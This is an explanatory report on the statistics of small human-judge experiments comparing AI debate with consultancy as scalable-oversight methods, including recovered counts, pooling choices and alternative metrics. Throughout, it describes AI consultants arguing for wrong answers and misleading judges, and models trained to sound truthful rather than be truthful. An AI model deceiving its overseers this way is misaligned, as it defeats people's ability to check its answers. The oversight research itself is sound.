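# Bayesian estimation and pooling of small human-judge studies of AI debate and consultancy

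## What human-judge oversight experiments measure, and why one study rarely settles the question

Debate and consultancy are two procedures for getting a trustworthy answer from AI systems that know more than the person asking. In a debate, two systems argue for opposing answers, while in a consultancy one system argues for a single answer. In both, a human judge decides what to believe. Since 2022, researchers have run a handful of experiments to find out which procedure leads judges to the right answer more often. Most of the experiments are small, and their results do not all agree. Bayesian statistics suits this evidence because it expresses uncertainty about an effect as a probability distribution, revises that distribution as data come in, and can combine several studies into one estimate.

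The wider problem is called scalable oversight. Companies train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experimentation, where raters who do not understand the science cannot tell whether the report is correct. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that in that case, training teaches the model to sound truthful rather than to be truthful.

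Testing a remedy is difficult because the experimenter has to know the right answer to score a judge, yet the worry is about questions whose answers nobody can check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed getting around this by giving the advisers information that the judge cannot see, so that the advisers' greater knowledge stands in for better thinking.

Several later experiments did this with a reading test, using questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. In these experiments the texts were mostly science-fiction stories. The debaters can read the story, but the judge sees only the question, two possible answers, the arguments, and any short passages the debaters quote. Judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment started 91% of debates nearly undecided, giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. By the end of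 a debate between humans, they had seen an average of 3.5% of the story. The experiment measures how often a judge in that position picks the right answer. Guessing would give 50%, so nearly all of the accuracy above that must come from the session.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) concede in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that their experts' only advantage over the judges is access to the text, whereas future systems may also reason better than the people judging them.

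### The protocols

The judge is the person who decides which answer is correct, though some experiments use a weaker AI model instead. A judgment is one decision by one judge on one question. The two are easy to confuse when counting. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) analysed 896 judgments from only 68 people.

In a debate, the experimenter assigns the correct answer to one debater and a wrong answer to the other. The debaters argue for some number of rounds, the judge may be able to question them, and then the judge picks an answer. A consultancy works the same way but with a single consultant, who is assigned the correct answer half the time and defends the assigned answer whether or not it is true. Michael and colleagues gave the consultant twice the space of a debater, so that the judge could read the same amount of argument per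 round in both formats.

Consultancy is an odd baseline because the adviser is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues meant it as a worst case of RLHF, in which a single unreliable expert goes unchallenged. It also partly resembles ordinary use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge. But an ordinary assistant is usually wrong less than half the time, and its user knows that.

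In open consultancy, the adviser argues for the answer it chose itself, so it is right as often as the model is. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to a 2024 proposal by Roger, who also wanted the adviser trained to be convincing. Later experiments mostly dropped that requirement. Open consultancy is much easier for the judge than ordinary consultancy, where a judge who always agrees with the adviser scores 50%. In the first experiment in *Confirmation bias*, the model was right on 75% of the questions, so a judge who always agreed would have scored 75%.

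A debate can therefore beat a consultancy without being very useful. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, suspect that the 50/50 consultant is a weak baseline for this reason, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) similarly criticizes the use of consultants who must defend answers they would not endorse. Some experiments add another baseline, in which the judge answers without an adviser.

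### The argument for debate

The case for debate rests on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In their example, two debaters advise someone on where to go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could not have listed all these considerations, but each reply exposes a flaw in the one before, and the exchange stops at a point simple enough to judge. A debater who opens with a bad answer should lose, because the opponent can go straight to its weakest spot. The full case for an answer may be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, but the debate follows only the branch that two strong opponents thought decisive. Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from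 complexity theory. A judge with limited computing time who checks a single answer can handle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to verify once supplied. The same judge watching a perfectly played debate can handle PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in long board games and is generally thought to be far larger.

Perfect play is a strong assumption. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note that the 2018 version can require an honest debater to take an exponential number of steps, and they design protocols that avoid this. The human side is harder to fix through protocol design. Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whatever they wanted to hear, and they said that whether lying is harder than refuting in a given setting was an empirical question, which it still is. In *An alignment safety case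 sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out an argument that a debate-trained system would be safe to deploy. One of its four main claims is that a system that does well at debate is mostly honest. Experiments with human judges test a small part of that claim, namely whether judges can find the truth in debates as today's debaters conduct them. They don't test what a system would learn from being trained to win.

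### Why the studies are small

Human debates take a long time to collect. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, 12 of them undergraduates from a university debating team, and needed nearly a year to get from the first pilots to final results. Debaters had to read each story before arguing about it, and nobody could judge two questions on the same story, because the first session would reveal information relevant to the second. In that time the researchers collected 413 sessions, divided among four conditions.

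Using AI debaters removes the need to recruit human debaters, but researchers still have to find suitable judges and questions. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 judges, trained and tested them, and kept 21. The judging took more than a thousand hours. They collected 6,476 judgments, 953 of them in the final test, and their rule against reusing stories limited them to 200 usable questions across all their human experiments. Rahman and colleagues, who wanted judges with particular prior beliefs about COVID-19, screened 650 candidates to find 68 judges.

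Experts would cost far more. The annotators Snorkel AI recruited for *JudgmentBench* (2026), a comparison of two ways to grade professional work, typically earned $100 to $150 an hour. At that rate, a thousand hours would cost $100,000 to $150,000 (own calculation). Training can cost more than the work itself. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), a paper on video captioning, reports that new annotators need 1.5 to 3 months of paid training before they are accurate enough to use. These costs may help explain why Kenton and colleagues used language models as judges.

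### The statistical terms

An invented experiment has two arms, meaning two groups of judgments made under different protocols. Judges are correct in 80 of 100 judgments after debate and 70 of 100 after consultancy. From here on, all calculations are this report's own and use invented numbers, except where a study is named.

**Odds** are correct judgments divided by wrong ones, which gives 80/20 = 4 after debate and 70/30 = 2.33 after consultancy. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.71. The **log odds ratio** is the natural logarithm of this ratio, 0.54. Zero means no difference between debate and consultancy, and swapping the two only changes the sign.

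A second run of the same experiment would give slightly different counts. The **standard error** is the typical size of that variation in the estimate. For a log odds ratio it is the square root of the summed reciprocals of the four counts:

√(1/80 + 1/20 + 1/70 + 1/30) = 0.33

Nearly half of the sum comes from the 20 wrong judgments after debate. When judges are mostly right, precision depends on the number of mistakes, which can be small even when the total number of judgments is large. The formula also assumes that judgments are independent. If decisions by the same judge or about the same story tend to be right or wrong together, the true standard error is larger. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their sessions do not strictly meet the independence assumption.

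The **likelihood** of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis is true. Suppose a judge gets 8 questions right out of 10. The probability of that is 0.30 if the judge's true accuracy is 80%, and 0.04 if the judge is guessing.

The **prior** is the probability of a hypothesis before seeing the data, and the **posterior** is its probability afterwards. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood, then rescales the results to sum to one. If those two hypotheses had equal priors, the posterior probability of the first is 0.302/(0.302 + 0.044) = 87%.

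A real effect can take any value, so in practice the prior is a curve. For the 80-against-70 experiment, let the prior for the log odds ratio be a normal curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. If accuracy after consultancy is 70%, this prior puts accuracy after debate between 47% and 86% with 95% probability, which is a fairly wide range. With a normal approximation to the likelihood, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed log odds ratio, 0.54. The prior's weight is one over its squared standard deviation, or 4, and the data's weight is one over the squared standard error, or 9.1. The posterior mean is then 0.54 × 9.1/13.1 = 0.37, with a standard deviation of 1/√13.1 = 0.28.

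A 95% **credible interval** is a range that contains 95% of the posterior probability. Here it runs from −0.17 to 0.92. If accuracy after consultancy is held at 70%, this interval corresponds to an accuracy after debate of 66% to 85%. The probability that debate helps at all is about 91%, though a different prior would change that figure.

### Two meanings of "not significant"

Most of the published studies report p-values instead. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two protocols were equally good. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. The invented experiment gives about 0.10, so its result would not count as significant, even though the best estimate is a gain of ten points.

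Two more invented experiments, one with 40 judgments in each arm and the other with 4,000, show the problem more clearly. In both, judges are right exactly 70% of the time after debate and after consultancy, so both have a p-value of 1. With the same prior as before, and consultancy again held at 70%, the small experiment gives a credible interval of 54% to 82% for accuracy after debate. That barely narrows the prior, and debate could still help greatly or do serious harm. The large experiment gives an interval of 68% to 72%, which is enough to decide against debate for anyone who would need a five-point gain to justify paying for a second debater. The p-value therefore doesn't distinguish an informative null like the large experiment, which is good evidence that any effect is small, from an uninformative null like the small one.

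Published work has the same problem. The abstract of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports p = 1.0 both for a rise from 50.56% to 58.43% after debates on related subtopics and for a fall from 51.25% to 48.75% after consultancy. It describes the first as a benefit that transfers and the second as no improvement, but the p-values alone support neither interpretation.

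Small studies will often fail to find a statistically significant effect even when debate works. If debate truly raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, an experiment with 100 independent judgments in each arm would reach significance only a little more than a third of the time. A reader who counted how many of several such experiments reached significance would probably conclude that debate doesn't work.

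Five experiments that each found 80 correct out of 100 against 70 out of 100 would all be non-significant, with p at about 0.10. Their combined data, 400 out of 500 against 350 out of 500, would give p below 0.001. Combining them is valid only if all five measured the same effect, and the real experiments differ in their tasks, their debaters and what they compare debate with. Can inconclusive studies this different still be combined to reach a conclusion?

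## The experiments and the numbers they supply

Combining the studies requires the number of judgments and the number of correct judgments in each arm. Papers rarely print both. Most give a percentage and a p-value, from which the reader has to calculate the counts. The designs matter too, because being correct was much harder in some experiments than in others. Some judges could search the source text, while others never saw it. Their familiarity with the question also varied, from knowing nothing about it to having held a view on it for years.

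### When judges could read the story

The two earliest experiments found no benefit from debate. In the first, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), hired writers read stories from QuALITY and argued for one of two answers. Each argument ran to at most 500 characters and came with one to three short extracts from the story. 194 crowdworkers then had 90 seconds to choose an answer, during which they could search the story. In one condition they had only the story, in another they also had the extracts, and in a third they had the arguments as well.

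Workers did best with the story and the extracts, and worst with the story alone. Adding the arguments produced no clear gain. Parrish and colleagues presented this result in a chart of how many of the three workers assigned to each question answered correctly, without exact counts. The experiment was fairly large. The released data contain 2,944 arguments, two per question. If three workers judged every question in every condition, there were about 4,400 judgments per condition (own calculation).

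The experiment may not have tested debate, because the writers worked independently and didn't respond to each other's arguments. The researchers suggested that debate might need rebuttals to work.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added rebuttals. One question is about the main concern of an alien ship that has trapped some humans. The right answer is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer argues that wanting captives unharmed is typical of bounty hunters. In the rebuttal, the other writer points out that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

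This time the judges were 16 freelancers, the better-performing half of a pilot group of 32. They had up to five minutes with the story for each judgment and could abstain. They chose correctly 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% after the opening statements, and 72.2% after the rebuttals. Excluding abstentions, they were correct 81% of the time without arguments and 78% after the rebuttals (own calculation). The researchers then changed the incentives so that judges should answer only when at least 75% sure, and judges were correct 83% of the time in both conditions (own calculation, again excluding abstentions).

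Parrish and colleagues tested these differences with a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which compares the same judges across conditions. They found no significant effect of the arguments. The degrees of freedom they report for a related test correspond to 13 judges, not 16 (own inference). With so few judges, the test could easily have missed a difference of a few points in either direction. The judges already had the story and the best extracts from it, so the arguments had little to add.

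### When only the debaters could read it

Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story. They chose questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the text but that every reader without a time limit got right. In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. The software highlighted genuine quotations so the judge could trust them. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and either continued or stopped. A scoring rule rewarded judges for putting a high probability on the right answer and deducted a little for every extra round.

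Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies. The researchers compared the two percentages with a proportion test, which treats every judgment as independent, and got p = 0.04. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies. Judges in consultancies did worst when the consultant was dishonest. Consultants assigned the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

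This comparison is less reliable than a randomized one because of how the researchers collected the data. The 19 participants served as both debaters and judges, and six of them were on the research team. Debates began in February 2023, but the team developed the consultancy baseline only in June and added AI debaters in July. Judges therefore had more practice by the time they saw a consultancy. If practice helps, the true advantage of debate is larger than the measured one. But the mix of participants also changed over those months, which could have biased the result in either direction. Michael and colleagues ran additional checks that partly control for these differences.

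They also had people judge sessions argued by a 2023 version of GPT-4 that could process a whole story. Judges were right in 78% of the 87 debates and 80% of the 76 consultancies. This is an uninformative null in the sense introduced earlier, because a conventional 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a 15-point loss for debate to a 10-point gain (own calculation).

GPT-4 was a poor substitute for a skilled human as either debater or consultant. It supplied less than half as much quotation per round as the human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates had already appeared. It was also bad at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when the AI consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one.

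Khan and colleagues used the same kind of question and tried to make the AI debaters more persuasive. Their main experiment used GPT-4-Turbo, released in November 2023. For each argument, the model wrote 16 versions and a preference model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Sessions lasted three rounds, with 150 words per argument for a debater and 300 for a consultant.

The 21 judges worked through 47 questions under four protocols. In the static protocols, the judge read a finished transcript, while in the interactive ones, the judge could question the debaters or the consultant during the exchange. Consultancy requires someone to question the consultant, so a language model did this in the static version.

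The final test produced 953 judgments, or about 238 per protocol if they divided evenly (own calculation). Judges were right 88% of the time after debate and 78% after consultancy. The difference was significant in the static version (p = 0.001) and barely significant in the interactive one (p = 0.048). Because accuracy after debate was identical in the two versions, the larger p-value suggests that consultancy worked somewhat better when a human asked the questions, although Khan and colleagues found no significant difference between static and interactive sessions.

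In a separate experiment with 480 judgments on 24 questions, judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Accuracy with debate was 28 points higher, but the two figures come from different questions, so this comparison is less reliable than the one with consultancy.

Before the final test, the researchers ran seven smaller experiments with 2,362 judgments, adjusting the models, prompts and word limits as they went. Debate beat consultancy in every experiment that included both. The first used the same version of GPT-4 as Michael and colleagues, without selecting the most persuasive arguments, so that model's weakness cannot fully explain why Michael and colleagues found no benefit from debate with AI debaters. With 163 judgments, chance is another obvious explanation.

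### When judges already had a view

Judges of a story they have never read start close to 50%, but Rahman and colleagues chose a subject on which people already had opinions. They took 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. One was that homemade cloth masks are worse than surgical masks at blocking aerosols. Two copies of GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, argued over each claim for three rounds and cited sources that the researchers supplied. The judge could question the debaters. Of the 68 judges, half held mainstream views about the pandemic and half were sceptical.

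Every judge answered once before the session and once after it. Over 448 debates, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Over 448 consultancies, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Rahman and colleagues report the final 10-point gap between debate and consultancy as significant at p < 0.01. Nearly two of those points were already present in the judges' first answers. Because these judges were right more than 60% of the time before the sessions, debate raised their accuracy by only about seven points.

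Their breakdown of the consultancies shows how much judges deferred to the consultant. Judges were right in 183 of 218 sessions (84%) when the consultant was right, but in only 86 of 230 (37%) when the consultant was wrong (own calculation from the published percentages). The pattern was similar in the reading experiments with human consultants, where most wrong judgments also came from the half of sessions with a dishonest consultant.

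There were fewer judges than sessions. Those who judged debates averaged 8.8 each, which implies that only about 51 of the 68 participants judged any. The average for consultancy was 6.6, which is consistent with all 68 having judged consultancies (own calculations).

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, avoids that problem because each participant judged only one session. The questions covered technologies that few people know much about, such as 3D-printed organs or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). One asked whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded exploratory research and then lost interest. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, argued both sides in three turns of at most 100 words. The debaters' advantage was that they knew more than the judge, not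 that they had a hidden text.

The researchers recruited about 690 people online and report keeping 507, divided among five conditions, although the condition sizes they give add up to 493. In the two conditions relevant here, the 92 people who read a debate went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, and the 80 who chatted with a consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The paper uses McNemar's test, which compares the number of people who switched from wrong to right with the number who switched from right to wrong. After debate, 19 people switched to the right answer and 4 switched away from it (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). After consultancy, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it (p = 1.0).

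The paper summarizes this as debate improving accuracy where consultancy does not, but its two tests each compare a group with its own starting point, not debate with consultancy. Final accuracy was 8.9 points higher with debate, and a proportion test on that difference gives p = 0.25 (own calculation). The debate group also began ten points behind, probably in part because only 51% of its members held the correct general belief about their topic, against 60% of the consultancy group. Measured by improvement, debate's advantage is therefore 19 points. That figure allows for the unequal start, but it also depends on how well each group happened to do before the session.

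The other three conditions include debate judgments that the headline figure leaves out. In two of them, people read a debate and answered alone before discussing it with others. They were right in 80 of 127 cases and 57 of 105. Adding the 53 correct answers from the first 92 people gives 190 out of 324, or 58.6% (own calculation), which is close to the headline figure and based on more than three times as many people. In the third condition, people read a debate on one question and then answered a related one, so their 52 correct answers out of 89 measure something else.

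### Two sets of results less favourable to debate

In 2024, researchers at New York University ran two pilots with coding questions and five judges, then abandoned the project. The judges got 8 of 10 debates right in each pilot. They got 10 of 10 consultancies right in the first pilot and 9 of 10 in the second. Over both pilots, the two protocols differ by only three correct judgments, so the result is very weak evidence that consultancy is better. It should still be included because it is the only coding result among these experiments and one of the few in which consultancy came out ahead.

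The two studies in *Confirmation bias* by Recchia and colleagues are much larger. The first gave one-turn debates to 192 people, with a model that was right on 75% of the questions. In the second, 106 people answered 48 questions each, for about 5,000 judgments (own calculation). Average accuracy was 0.73 in one condition and 0.74 in the other. A difference of one percentage point over that many judgments is closer to an informative null than anything in Michael and colleagues' AI sessions, though the judgments come from only 106 people.

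Other human-judge experiments may exist, since a survey of this literature can easily miss a relevant study. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate*, for example, cites the two experiments by Parrish and colleagues and those of Michael, Khan and Rahman, but not *Confirmation bias*. It also mentions a 2024 experiment by Shi and colleagues in which people read debates between several AI personas. As described there, the experiment measured how far people's beliefs moved, which cannot be turned into a count of correct answers.

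### Recovering the counts

A rounded percentage and a sample size are often enough to determine the exact number of correct answers. Michael and colleagues report 74% accuracy in 96 human consultancies, and 71 correct answers is the only count that rounds to 74%. In the same way, 78% of 87 AI debates must be 68 correct answers, and 80% of 76 AI consultancies must be 61.

The number of correct answers is harder to work out for the human debates, because both 129 and 130 out of 154 round to 84%. A second table shows that it was 130, which leaves 24 wrong judgments. Michael and colleagues read through every session in which the judge was wrong and listed how often each kind of mistake occurred. For debates, the percentages include 13%, 29%, 38% and 46%, which are 3, 7, 9 and 11 out of 24. With 25 wrong judgments, 13% would be impossible, because 3 out of 25 is 12% and 4 out of 25 is 16%. For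 consultancies, every percentage in the table is a multiple of 4, as expected with 25 wrong judgments.

The published p-value also fits a count of 130 correct debates. An ordinary proportion test with that count gives p = 0.043, which rounds to the reported 0.04, while 129 would give 0.059 (own calculations). One more wrong answer from a judge would therefore have made the best-known result with human debaters non-significant, although the evidence would have been almost the same.

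Khan and colleagues give the total number of wrong judgments, 161 out of 953, and say that judges were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. Those figures allow anywhere from 51 to 66 wrong judgments after debate. Khan and colleagues also published a table of error types, and three of its entries are enough to find the exact number:

- One kind of error accounts for 4% of the wrong debate judgments. Within the possible range, that has to be two judgments, and two judgments round to 4% only if the total is 57 or less.
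- Another kind accounts for 5%. That has to be three judgments, and the total must then be at least 55.
- Two other kinds account for 26% each. No whole number out of 55 or 56 rounds to 26%, but 15 out of 57 does.

So 57 judgments were wrong after debate, which leaves 104 after consultancy. The consultancy percentages in the same table are also consistent with a total of 104. For example, the most common error, failing to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, accounts for 74%, or 77 of the 104.

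The sizes of the two arms are slightly uncertain because the rounded error rates are consistent with anywhere from 470 to 490 debates, with consultancies making up the rest of the 953. Khan and colleagues say that each judge did about the same number under each protocol, so the natural assumption is an even split, with 419 correct out of 476 after debate and 373 out of 477 after consultancy. Any other split in that range would change either accuracy by less than one point. It would not change the number of errors, which mostly determines the precision of the estimate.

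Rahman and colleagues report percentages to one decimal place, so only one count out of 448 matches each overall result: 314 correct answers after debate and 269 after consultancy. The counts recovered in the same way for mainstream and sceptical judges add up to the same totals, as do the counts split by whether the consultant was right and whether the judge had agreed at the start. An error in the recovered counts would probably have shown up in one of these sums.

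The appendix to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* gives group sizes and percentages to two decimals, which yield counts of 53 correct out of 92 people after debate and 39 out of 80 after consultancy. The numbers of people who switched answers match both counts. In the debate group, 38 people were right at the start, 4 of them switched away from the right answer and 19 others switched to it, which leaves 53. In the consultancy group, 41 were right at the start, 18 switched away and 16 switched to the right answer, which leaves 39.

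The method fails when the total is unknown. In Parrish and colleagues' two-turn experiment, the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions among judges who saw arguments fit totals of 309 and 324 judgments equally well.

The table below lists the experiments that compared debate with an ordinary consultancy. It leaves out the two experiments by Parrish and colleagues, which had no consultant, and the two studies by Recchia and colleagues. The figures for Carro and colleagues' October 2026 experiment cover only the 92 people in the main debate condition. The years are when the AI debaters were released. The newest, Claude Opus 4.5, was a year old by the end of 2026.

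| Experiment | Task | Debaters | Judges | Correct after debate | Correct after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human sessions | Hidden story | People | From a pool of 19 | 130/154 (84.4%) | 71/96 (74.0%) |
| Michael and colleagues, AI sessions | Hidden story | GPT-4 (2023) | From the same pool | 68/87 (78.2%) | 61/76 (80.3%) |
| Khan and colleagues, final test | Hidden story | GPT-4-Turbo (2023) | 21 | about 419/476 (88.0%) | about 373/477 (78.2%) |
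| New York University, first pilot | Coding | Not listed | 5 over both pilots | 8/10 (80%) | 10/10 (100%) |
| New York University, second pilot | Coding | Not listed | 5 over both pilots | 8/10 (80%) | 9/10 (90%) |
| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 claims | GPT-4o (2024) | 68 | 314/448 (70.1%) | 269/448 (60.0%) |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* | Little-known technologies | Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 172 | 53/92 (57.6%) | 39/80 (48.8%) |

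## Choosing a common comparison and a common scale

An average of several results is meaningful only if every study estimated the same quantity. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, judges were right 28 percentage points more often after debate than with no help, and 10 points more often than after consultancy. The average of those figures, 19 points, doesn't measure the benefit of debate over either alternative. This mistake is harder to spot when the figures come from different papers that all report that debate helps.

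### What the studies compare debate with

The most common comparison is between debate and consultancy. It is meant to show what an opponent adds, but it also changes how often someone defends the right answer, which is always in a debate and only half the time in a consultancy. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that a win for debate therefore shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time. Double consultancy, in which two advisers argue for opposing answers but never reply to each other, would separate the two changes. In the extended version of their paper, Recchia and colleagues mention a 2024 study that found it the strongest of several baselines, and *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses it with language models as judges. None of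 the human experiments that compared debate with consultancy included it.

Comparing debate with unaided judgment makes debate look much better, at least in the reading experiments. Khan and colleagues' unaided judges saw nothing of the story, so the 28-point gain includes the value of the quotations as well as the argument. When Parrish and colleagues removed that advantage by giving every judge the story and the best extracts from it, the benefit of debate disappeared.

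A judge's own earlier answer is another possible baseline. Rahman and colleagues recorded one, as did *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate*. This comparison removes differences between people, but it can't show whether an improvement came from the debate or from thinking about the question again unless a second group answers twice without a debate.

Some experiments compare debates only with other debates. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes an experiment, planned for 400 participants, on whether features such as jargon and verbosity on one side of a debate shift judges towards that side. The result may help explain why debates fail, but it can't be pooled with estimates that compare debate with an adviser.

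### An adviser who is usually right

Judges' accuracy after consultancy depends heavily on how often the consultant is right. Rahman and colleagues' judges were right in 84% of sessions with a correct consultant and 37% of sessions with a wrong one. If those rates held and the consultant were right 75% of the time, judges would be right in 0.75 × 84% + 0.25 × 37% = 72% of sessions, slightly more than the 70% after debate. Accuracy would be the same after consultancy and debate if the consultant were right about 70% of the time.

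The table shows the same calculation for Michael and colleagues' experiment. The figures are this report's own calculations, and those for human consultants assume that exactly half of the consultants were honest.

| Sessions | Consultant right 50% of the time | 75% | 90% | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 61% | 72% | 79% | 70% |
| Michael and colleagues, human | 74% | 81% | 85% | 84% |
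| Michael and colleagues, AI | 80% | 77% | 75% | 78% |

With skilled human debaters, judges do better with debate than with consultancy until the consultant is right almost 90% of the time. In the AI row, judges' accuracy with consultancy falls as the consultant is right more often, because they caught GPT-4's lies more often than they believed its true arguments. That is a reason not to take the calculation too literally. It assumes that judges' behaviour stays the same, but people who know that an adviser is usually right will probably agree with it more often. An adviser who chooses its own answer may also make different mistakes. Kenton and colleagues, who used language models as judges, found that judges did worse when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer itself than when the experimenters had assigned it. They suspect that the questions a consultant gets wrong are harder than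 average.

In Recchia and colleagues' first study of open consultancy with people, everyone could talk freely with GPT-3.5, and half also read a one-turn debate. Those without the debate were right 69% of the time and those with it 73%. If the two groups were equal in size, the log odds ratio is 0.19 with a standard error of 0.16 (own calculation), which is consistent with no effect. Both groups scored below the 75% they would have reached by always agreeing with the model, but the shortfall was significant only for the group without the debate.

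Their second study gave people GPT-4's answers and about 20 minutes per question for online research, with or without a list of research suggestions written by the model. It did not test debate. Participants spent roughly 1,700 hours checking answers in total (own calculation), and neither group did better than GPT-4's own answers.

Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no public test in which any oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model (one of the most capable available) as the adviser. This still appears to be true in December 2026, though a counterexample could have gone unnoticed. The October 2026 experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* used a recent model, but it assigned the consultant's answers instead of letting the consultant choose them, so it did not test open consultancy.

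The closest new evidence comes from Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, who collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. Committees of three people were right 62.5% of the time without help, while Claude Sonnet alone was right 65.3% of the time. With three candidate answers from Sonnet, the committees were right 61.7% of the time. When Gemini instead divided the task into smaller questions, they were right 64.5% of the time, about a point above Gemini alone. Neither kind of help was debate, and no group saw just one model's answer, so the study doesn't test the statement directly, but it suggests why open consultancy is hard to beat. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, the committees' accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with Sonnet's candidates. Shi and colleagues caution that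 these are observational comparisons.

Language models have done better as judges. According to *When does debate help a weak judge*, a post about the experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate beat open consultancy in five of eight pairings of debater and judge, mostly by helping the judge reject wrong answers. By contrast, Kenton and colleagues found that on tasks with a hidden article, judges were more accurate after open consultancy than after a debate in which one debater chose its answer. The debate judges were much better at noticing when that choice was wrong, but the debaters chose correctly 88% of the time, so there were few such cases.

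The baseline also rises as models improve. If an adviser is right 95% of the time, judges using a protocol must score above 95% to do better than they would by always agreeing with the adviser. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) sets a similar standard, that people and AI together should do better than either alone, and notes that this is harder when the AI is already better than the people.

### Agent score difference

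Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, picked the correct answer to more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so OpenTrust would score very well without any oversight. OpenTrust's accuracy comes from the honesty of current models, whereas oversight is supposed to work on models that may not be honest. They also argue that the earlier debate experiments don't generalize to other protocols. To measure accuracy after consultancy, an experimenter has to decide how often the consultant will lie, and that decision can determine which protocol scores higher.

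Their alternative is the agent score difference, which measures how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth:

agent score difference = log(p<sub>true</sub>) − log(p<sub>false</sub>)

Here p<sub>true</sub> is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the AI argues for it, and p<sub>false</sub> is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the AI argues for that one. If a judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score is 0.29. The score is zero for a judge who always believes the AI, so OpenTrust no longer looks good.

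When both debaters speak at once, the judge reads the same transcript whichever one is being scored. The judge's probabilities for the two answers therefore add up to one, and the score depends only on the judge's accuracy. This is not true of consultancy, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments were wrong to compare debate and consultancy on accuracy. In their own small experiment, with 100 questions and GPT-4o mini as the judge, debate scored highest, and consultancy scored lower than letting the judge answer alone.

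The objection is weaker when the judge picks an answer and the consultant is right exactly half the time. Suppose the judge is right in a share *a* of sessions with an honest consultant and a share *b* of sessions with a dishonest one. The judge believes honest consultants with frequency *a* and dishonest ones with frequency 1 − *b*. Accuracy is (*a* + *b*)/2, so the difference between these frequencies, *a* + *b* − 1, is twice the accuracy minus one. The same formula holds for debate. Ranking protocols by accuracy is therefore the same as ranking them by how much more often judges believe the truth than a lie (own derivation). In Rahman and colleagues' data, the difference is 40 percentage points for debate and 21 for consultancy.

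The logarithm makes the two measures disagree. A judge who believes honest consultants 40% of the time and liars 20% of the time scores 0.69. A judge who believes honest consultants 90% of the time and liars 60% of the time scores only 0.41, despite being right more often (65% against 60%). It isn't obvious that the first judge provides better oversight.

The simple difference is also called Youden's J, which doctors use to assess diagnostic tests. *When does debate help a weak judge* reports recalculating its results with J because J is zero for a judge who guesses at random, even when the adviser is right much more than half the time.

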